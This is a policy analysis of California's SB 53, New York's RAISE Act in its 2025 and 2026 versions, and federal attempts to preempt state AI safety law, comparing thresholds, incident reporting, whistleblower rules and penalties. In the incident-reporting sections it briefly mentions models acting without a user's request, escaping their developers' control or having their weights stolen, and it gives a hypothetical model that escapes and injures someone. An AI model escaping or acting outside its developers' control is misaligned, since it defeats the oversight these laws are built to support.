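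Companies' safety commitments were vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments, and that it is "legally unclear" what would violate SB 53.

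The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make more specific promises.

A company can also weaken its promises later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety policies. Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The new version compared the pace only with "historical rates", while the company's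 announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

SB 53's requirement to justify changes does little to expose such edits, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu found that companies' published accounts of their revisions failed to fully identify 64 percent of the material changes. They missed 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones. The overall figure fell to 30 percent when a change counted as disclosed if the account at least mentioned the relevant group of commitments. By the stricter test, the rate was 60 percent for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for those afterward, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made any difference.

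These figures are uncertain because AI models did much of the classification and nobody other than Zhu checked it independently. Some of the policies may also not be the ones that SB 53 makes binding. The study used revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, but Anthropic also has a separate, less well-known Frontier Compliance Framework that closely follows SB 53's wording. A company with two such documents could leave its ambitious promises out of the enforceable one.

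Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not of the largest one. Such a rule would require little extra work from companies. They could still weaken a promise, but they would have to disclose that they had done so.

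Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents the more favorable view that SB 53 turns years of voluntary commitments into obligations that people can evaluate and the state can enforce. Before 2026, a company could ignore its safety policy without breaking any law written to prevent that. Publication also creates some pressure against weak promises, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

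A $1 million fine is probably too small to make a company with billions in revenue weaken its framework, or to make it keep a promise that would delay a valuable product. If SB 53 improves safety plans, it will probably be because companies care about being caught breaking them, so it matters whether employees can report what they see.

### Which employees the law protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 makes this older law much more useful at AI companies. A large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework, conceals a critical safety incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, and any employee who reports this to the government is protected. The Institute for Law & AI considers the act's main success on whistleblowing to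 be that employees can now report more. But employees have fewer violations to report if their company's framework is vague.

SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that don't involve a violation of law, but only for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 does not expressly protect reports to journalists.

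The company may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report or use a contract or policy to prevent one. It must notify covered employees of their rights. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. Every quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

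Critics argue that this protects too few people. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, notes that it leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address these risks. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, automotive and railroad industries cover contractors as well as employees. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in their models.

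How many employees qualify depends on how courts read the definition. SB 53's whistleblower provisions have their own list of critical safety incidents, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that anyone responsible for information security might therefore qualify, and that could be a substantial share of a company's staff. On a narrower reading, only the safety team, or just its members who work on catastrophic risks, would qualify. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. If so, the critics are right about contractors and product engineers but may underestimate how many security and safety staff are protected.

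Supporters of the narrow definition worry about misuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had whistleblower protections, more might use them in ways that were unfair to the companies. The companies' worry about bad publicity is not very convincing, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not disclosures to the press.

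The trade groups argued that existing law was sufficient and that one industry should not have special rules. They also thought that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger", and that laws protecting reports of illegal conduct set a clearer standard. But a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law, particularly if it promised little in its framework, and an employee who reported only the danger would have no protection under section 1102.5.

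Wiener called this protection for reporting lawful but dangerous practices "a very bold new step". It is new to California's general whistleblower law, but the state's health care law already covers reports of unsafe conditions, and New York protects employees in any industry who report substantial dangers to public health or safety.

Covered employees may also hesitate to report because the threshold for catastrophic risk is high. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, exact harms are very hard to predict with a technology this new, and the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. Employees can use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but if they lack reasonable cause for that belief and the company identifies and punishes them, they may have no claim under SB 53.

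If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can also recover their legal fees. Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages, but Greenberg Traurig and the Institute for Law & AI both expect damages to be available, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a large frontier developer.

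### Federal standards, local rules and annual reviews

OES can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. The federal rule or guidance must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this option must tell OES, and it violates California law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could lose access to information about incidents. The option does not apply to frameworks or transparency reports.

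SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not require the audits that the legislature removed from the bill.

Three state bodies must report to the legislature every year, beginning in January 2027. OES will summarize the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will summarize reports from covered employees. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information, so readers may learn little if only a few companies have reported anything.

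The Department of Technology will recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department could recommend replacing compute and revenue with measures based on what models can do.

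### CalCompute

SB 53 also revives SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and again makes it depend on funding from the legislature. The consortium that would design the cluster has four members from universities and national laboratories, four technology experts, three labor representatives and three from public-interest groups. The consortium must report by January 1, 2027 on what CalCompute would cost, who would run it and who could use it, and then dissolve.

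## New York's RAISE Act: the bill of June 2025 and the law of March 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, when California's SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing. The bill drew more on SB 1047 and would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace it, and the replacement takes most of its wording from SB 53. New York mainly added supervision by a new state office, which registers the largest developers, charges them for its costs and can write further rules.

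### Which models and companies the June bill covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first repeated SB 1047's test of more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. A model had to meet both conditions, although the automatically generated summary on BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, presents them as alternatives. The cost included only the final training run, at published cloud prices, so a company could leave out its experiments and failed attempts.

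The second definition covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if the original met the first definition and the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models that might be as dangerous as large ones.

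The bill imposed duties only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. If a company spent $150 million on a model and another $8 million distilling it into a cheaper version, the bill covered both. If a startup distilled the same original for $8 million, its copy would also be a frontier model, but the startup would have no duties until it had made 13 of them. The distillation clause kept large companies from releasing distilled models outside the rules, but it did very little about outsiders who copied someone else's model.

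The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Unlike SB 1047, the bill had no separate category for cyberattacks and no catch-all for comparable harms.

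When a person used a model to do the damage, the developer was responsible only if three things were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- Better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The second condition might have weakened the bar on deployment in the cases legislators feared most, because the bar depended on the definition of critical harm. Very few people try to build biological weapons, so a developer could argue that such an attack was a foreseeable consequence of releasing a chatbot but never a probable one.

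### What large developers would have had to do

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm, defenses against theft by sophisticated attackers, and the procedure for testing the model. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The tests had to cover whether the model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, combined it with other software or ran it with more computing power. Running a model with more computing power can improve its abilities after training, and a threshold based on training does not measure that improvement.

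The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and privacy, and send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, both could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The company also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 has neither the provision for access on request nor the requirement to keep such records.

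The most important provision barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model for anything other than training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer could therefore test a risky model internally but could not use it to write the company's software.

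The bill required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Incidents included actual critical harm and four kinds of event nearly the same as those in SB 1047: a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use. Events of these four kinds counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but they counted even if nobody was hurt.

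The Attorney General could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047 set its maximums at 10 and 30 percent of a model's cost, which would be the same amounts for a $100 million model. The New York bill was stricter about when a company could be fined, because it allowed fines simply for failing to publish a protocol, while SB 1047 allowed most fines on developers only after harm or an imminent threat.

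Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* overstated the Attorney General's power when it objected that the bill gave the office "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General could only have brought a case, which a judge would have decided. But the bill gave the judge little guidance, because it lacked SB 1047's list of factors for courts to weigh.

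### When the audits and whistleblower protections went

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on March 27, 2025, with provisions for annual audits and whistleblower protection. The second version, which the Senate printed on June 3, kept both, according to FastDemocracy's *S 6953*. The third version, which Plural Policy's *S 6953* dates to June 9, dropped them, and both houses passed it three days later.

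| Provision | March 27 | June 3 | June 9, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | Every year | None |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Safety protocol before training | Required of new entrants | Required of new entrants | Not required |
| Maximum fines, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing power for all the company's frontier models | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
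| Harm by a person using the model | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | The same | Counts only under the three conditions above |
| Harm by a model | With limited human intervention | The same | With no meaningful human intervention |

The New York State Senate's March text would have given the auditor access to unredacted documents and required the company to publish a redacted version of the report. The audit requirement would have applied as soon as the law took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. Legislators removed the requirement before the vote. When California's Assembly privacy committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, it wrongly said that New York had just passed a bill mandating them.

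The whistleblower section was broader than the one California later enacted. It covered every employee and corporate officer of a large developer, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could tell the company or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk, even if the company had broken no law. A company that retaliated would have owed the employee up to $10,000 per violation. Losing this section mattered less than losing the audits, because New York's general labor law already protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety.

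The fines changed earlier, in the New York State Senate's June 3 version. The fixed amounts equal what the original percentages would have produced for a company that had spent $200 million on training. The maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $1 billion, but it rose for one that had spent only a little over $100 million.

In a less noticed change, the June 9 version also dropped the requirement in earlier texts that a protocol be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it. A developer could then write a vaguer protocol, and without audits, fewer outsiders would be able to check it.

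### The negotiation with Governor Hochul

The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until December 9. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains why her threats were credible at that time of year. In 2023 she waited until December 22 to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals, and then vetoed it.

Hochul initially proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The talks seemed deadlocked at first because the governor treated her proposal as her best offer and legislators could not accept a bill that much weaker. The two sides eventually agreed to start from California's text and strengthen it in several places.

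The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Hochul had wanted to replace with California's 15 days. They also won the new oversight office and stricter wording for developers' safety plans. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, and the law uses revenue instead of training costs to decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

The revenue test exempts some well-funded startups from the full duties. A startup that has raised $2 billion, spent $200 million training a model and earned $50 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the June bill, but has only the lighter duties under the agreed text. City & State pointed out that the June bill's cost test would also have reached developers in countries such as China, where AI companies tend to have lower revenue. The new test is broader in other cases. A company with $600 million in revenue and a model that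 took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $84 million, would have been outside the June bill but has the full duties under the agreed text.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. She objected in her approval memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote, that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She added that the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications", including frameworks with standardized criteria.

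Her criticism was partly fair, because nobody could say with confidence what an unreasonable risk was. But the agreement removed the duty to avoid such risks, rather than clarifying it, and required disclosure instead. A narrower solution would have kept the bar on deployment and listed the factors that a court should weigh, as SB 1047 did.

Both sponsors claimed victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country" in the face of technology and venture capital companies that wanted to write their own rules. Bores said the deal showed that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate press release from the day of the signing, they said they had won despite millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology companies.

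Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S8828, on January 8, 2026, with a matching Assembly bill, A9449. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the Assembly passed it on March 11 and that Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed and replaced the entire June text and moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On a literal reading, that stricter law was in force for eight days before she signed the amendment.

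### What the amended law shares with SB 53

The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S8828, uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. It also copies SB 53's main duties and its rules on redactions. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering the same ten subjects as California's, and must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

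The amended law is stricter than the June bill in some respects. It requires a separate report on each new model and regular summaries about internal use, which the June bill did not. The June bill prohibited only knowingly false or misleading statements in or about the documents it required, while the amended law can apply to a blog post or an interview. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Developers below the revenue threshold now have some duties, even if they spent less than $100 million on training.

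The amended law puts much weaker limits on what a company may do with a dangerous model. It requires companies to describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but a company that finds a serious risk may still deploy the model if its framework allows it. City & State reported that developers would have to provide a warning in their safety plans instead of holding back an unsafe model, but the enacted text does not require a warning. The law also omits the June bill's rule on distilled models, its requirement to keep test records, and the state's right to see nearly unredacted protocols.

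Unlike SB 53, New York's law has no whistleblower section and no equivalent of CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency, and New York's law has no such exception.

### Reporting within 72 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it did. The second condition may matter more than the number of hours. If a developer's engineers find strong evidence on Monday morning that a model escaped their control and injured someone, but need ten days to confirm it, New York's deadline is Thursday morning, because Monday's evidence established a reasonable belief. In California, the company has 15 days from when it "discovers" the incident, and it could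 argue that it did not discover the incident until the investigation ended.

The sponsors kept their faster deadline, but it applies to the same narrow set of events as California's and leaves out most of those it was meant for. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The June bill went further because it also counted thefts and control failures that had hurt nobody. City & State described that bill as going "a little further" than the compromise because companies would have had to report a threat they believed was imminent, but the June text contains no such rule.

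Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Under SB 53, a developer that takes this route need not tell California about the incident. New York closed this gap by requiring the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

Two small changes in wording affect the other documents. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while under SB 53 it must describe how the company "approaches" it. This gives the Attorney General a somewhat better argument against a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate". Large developers in both states can submit their summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than quarterly, but New York's office has to agree to the schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking for a less frequent one.

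### An office with power to write rules

The act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. That experience should help with inspecting confidential documents and penalizing large companies, though not with judging whether a test for biological weapons is any good.

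The office can adopt any rules needed to carry out the law. It can also consider requiring more reporting or publication if this would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information from after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of companies' frameworks. New York's office could probably also specify what "in detail" means if companies publish frameworks too vague to be useful. California gave no agency comparable power, so its legislature would have to pass another bill to fix the same problem.

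The examples of this power all concern information, so a rule requiring companies to publish more test results would be fairly easy to defend, but a rule ordering them to hire auditors or withhold a dangerous model would be much easier to challenge in court, especially since the legislature had dropped both ideas. Gounardes seems to have wanted firmer authority. In May 2026 he introduced a bill, described in LegiList's *S 10456*, that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It would restore part of the June bill's purpose, but a regulator, not a court, would define what is acceptable. The bill went to a Senate committee.

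The Reason Foundation's complaint about executive power applies better to the amended law than to the June bill it criticized. That bill didn't give any agency the power to make rules, but the governor's rewrite, which was supposed to make companies' obligations more specific, lets an executive agency decide some of them later.

Starting January 1, 2028, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, other information it considers relevant to safety, and any recommended changes to the law. California's first reports are due a year earlier but are narrower in scope. New York's office may also share incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government bodies, and these documents remain exempt from public records requests. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed sharing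 confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The state was slow to staff the office. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), a little over three months before the law took effect. She also said the state could require an AI "kill switch", an idea that Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, traced to California.

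### Registration, ownership and fees

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies must register by January 1.

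The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts for official inquiries, and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so many will have no owners to list. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred.

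The office must publish a list of the companies that register. This deals with a problem in California, where outsiders have to guess which companies SB 53 covers. Developers below the revenue threshold do not have to register, so New York's list will not include them.

A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, a small sum for a large developer. The Attorney General may be able to seek much more, because the act separately penalizes large developers that fail to transmit a required document.

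The fees may help enforcement more than the penalties do. The department divides all the costs of administering the law among large frontier developers, so the office does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. The act calls for "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether to divide the costs equally or by some measure such as revenue.

### Penalties and exemptions

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the June bill. As in California, only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking the main duties, and only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller developers must report an incident within 72 hours, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

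The higher maximum for repeat violations, $3 million, is a slightly stronger deterrent to companies that might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it is only 0.6 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The amended act also drops the June bill's express power to seek court orders, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Attorney General's office, would lead it and that hiring was under way. New York will therefore have one body to read companies' reports and another to take companies to court, both with staff assigned to AI.

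The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. The June bill exempted accredited universities anywhere, so an out-of-state university that trained a frontier model could now have duties in New York. Few universities could afford to train one at current prices. The act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York researchers.

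The law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This hardly limits its coverage of a chatbot available across the country, but it could matter for a model that a company trains and uses entirely in another state before release. If employees in a New York office also used the model, the state could argue that the model was operating partly in New York, but the act does not define that phrase.

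### The four texts compared

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and some costly fine-tuned versions | Models above 10^26 operations, with full duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and distilled versions above $5 million, if the developer has spent over $100 million | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
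| Bar on release | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Time to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
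| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | No provision | No provision |
| Rulemaking | State agency could change compute thresholds and write rules for auditors | No general power | None | Broad power for the new office |
| Maximum penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, mostly only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, plus $1,000 a day for not registering |

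### A common standard or the weaker text

The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the deal, calling the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" while there was no federal law. New York uses the same language as California for the framework, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company can write one framework and one report per model for both states. The remaining differences are easy to reconcile. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's, so the stricter rule will tend to become the national practice.

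But the need for a common standard does not explain why New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Differing state laws cause problems for companies when they define the same things differently or require conflicting actions. A company could have obeyed the ban and also published the framework that California requires. The legislature could have adopted SB 53's definitions and forms and kept the ban.

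A better argument for dropping the rule is that developers rarely build a separate model for one state. If a New York court had found a model unreasonably risky, the developer might have withdrawn it everywhere, letting one state decide for the whole country. People who think such a model endangers the whole country may see this as a reason to keep the rule. SB 1047 would have given California courts similar influence.

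The opposite reading is that the states are racing toward the weakest law. City & State's account partly supports this. Legislators passed a bill with a bar on deployment, and the governor responded with a text that California had already weakened in talks with the industry. New York then copied the results of those talks, including the requirement that someone be hurt before most incidents count.

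Still, "race" is the wrong word, because states race to the bottom by relaxing their rules to attract companies from each other, and a developer gains little by moving out of New York or California. New York's law applies to developers whose models are used in the state, wherever they are based, and supporters of California's law expected the same of it. New York also improved on SB 53 in several ways, and other states have not treated the text the two laws share as a limit. Illinois lawmakers approved a bill with the outside checks that both California and New York left out.

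New York adopted California's weaker rules on what developers must do about dangerous models, but built a stronger system for supervising the developers. The largest developers already had to publish frameworks and model reports under California law, so New York's similar requirements will add little. Most of the law's value will come from the oversight office, the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the power to make rules.

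One serious drawback of copying the definitions is that both states' laws now have the same gaps. If an incident falls below California's reporting threshold, as officials there said of OpenAI's in July 2026, it will usually also fall below New York's. The June 2025 bill might have covered that kind of near miss if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York's office could try to require such reports under its power to add reporting requirements, which would be quicker than waiting for two legislatures to change their definitions.

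## Federal attempts to override the state laws, 2025 and 2026

Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one. Republicans tried to attach preemption to a budget bill in the spring of 2025 and to a defense bill that autumn. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but the order could not repeal them, and his administration asked Congress to override them. The main House bill of 2026 would put more in place of the state laws than the earlier proposals would have, with federal duties that are stricter than the states' in several respects.

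### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. A hostile analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that "AI system" covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, and that a clause which seemed to preserve some state laws preserved none. This reading was pessimistic, because the bill exempted general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. Still, the ban covered far more than frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) identified five areas of state law at risk, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI.

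Senate rules largely confine budget bills of this kind to fiscal matters, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. States could have kept their AI laws by giving up the money. A late compromise to shorten the ban to five years fell apart, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The vote came less than three weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and a week before Wiener added transparency requirements to SB 53. The House version would have prevented both states from enforcing their laws until 2035.

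### The executive order of December 2025

By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to carry preemption, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They chose the annual defense bill but later dropped the measure from it. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

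Trump signed his executive order on December 11. It gave federal agencies several jobs:

- The Attorney General had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had to make states with such laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband funds, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
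- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which was to leave alone state laws on matters such as child safety and the state's own purchases of AI.

The disclosure criterion could apply to SB 53, which mostly imposes disclosure duties. But the order did not suspend any state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and SB 53 took effect within three weeks of it.

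### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal executive branch. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, and a federal regulation can override a state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive order can override state law only if it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and no statute lets the president cancel a state's AI law. A developer that stopped publishing its framework because of the December order would still violate SB 53.

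The order can also cause trouble for states through lawsuits and grant conditions. A lawsuit costs a state money and creates uncertainty even if the state wins, but the Justice Department needs a legal ground to sue, and a judge decides whether that ground is valid. The federal government can attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court requires Congress to state them clearly and relate them to the program's purpose. A state that lost broadband money over an AI safety law could argue that Congress never authorized that condition. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications by wire and radio, and its authority over companies that train AI models is doubtful.

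The order may therefore have more influence on states that have not yet passed a law than on California or New York. A legislature considering a new bill has to weigh a possible lawsuit and the loss of funds against a benefit that is hard to measure.

### The March recommendations and the voluntary arrangements

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations that Congress preempt state AI laws that imposed undue burdens and stop states from regulating AI development, which it treated as an interstate activity with consequences for national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate development, so they were among the laws the plan would most clearly have displaced.

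The administration chose voluntary cooperation with frontier developers. At the start of June, Trump signed an order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, under which the government would use classified benchmark tests to identify the most capable models. Because the program is voluntary, it creates no duty that could conflict with SB 53. It could replace California's incident reports only if it met SB 53's test for federal substitutes.

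The approach was still informal in September, after AI companies had warned about the national security risks of their models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted Republican Senator Josh Hawley as saying that the administration was already doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted "a little more process around it". His bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing program. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, but also said the companies could "self-police". Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

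Officials may learn more about a model from voluntary tests than from any document published under SB 53. But companies can withdraw from the tests, and the public does not see the results.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

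Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have imposed federal duties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

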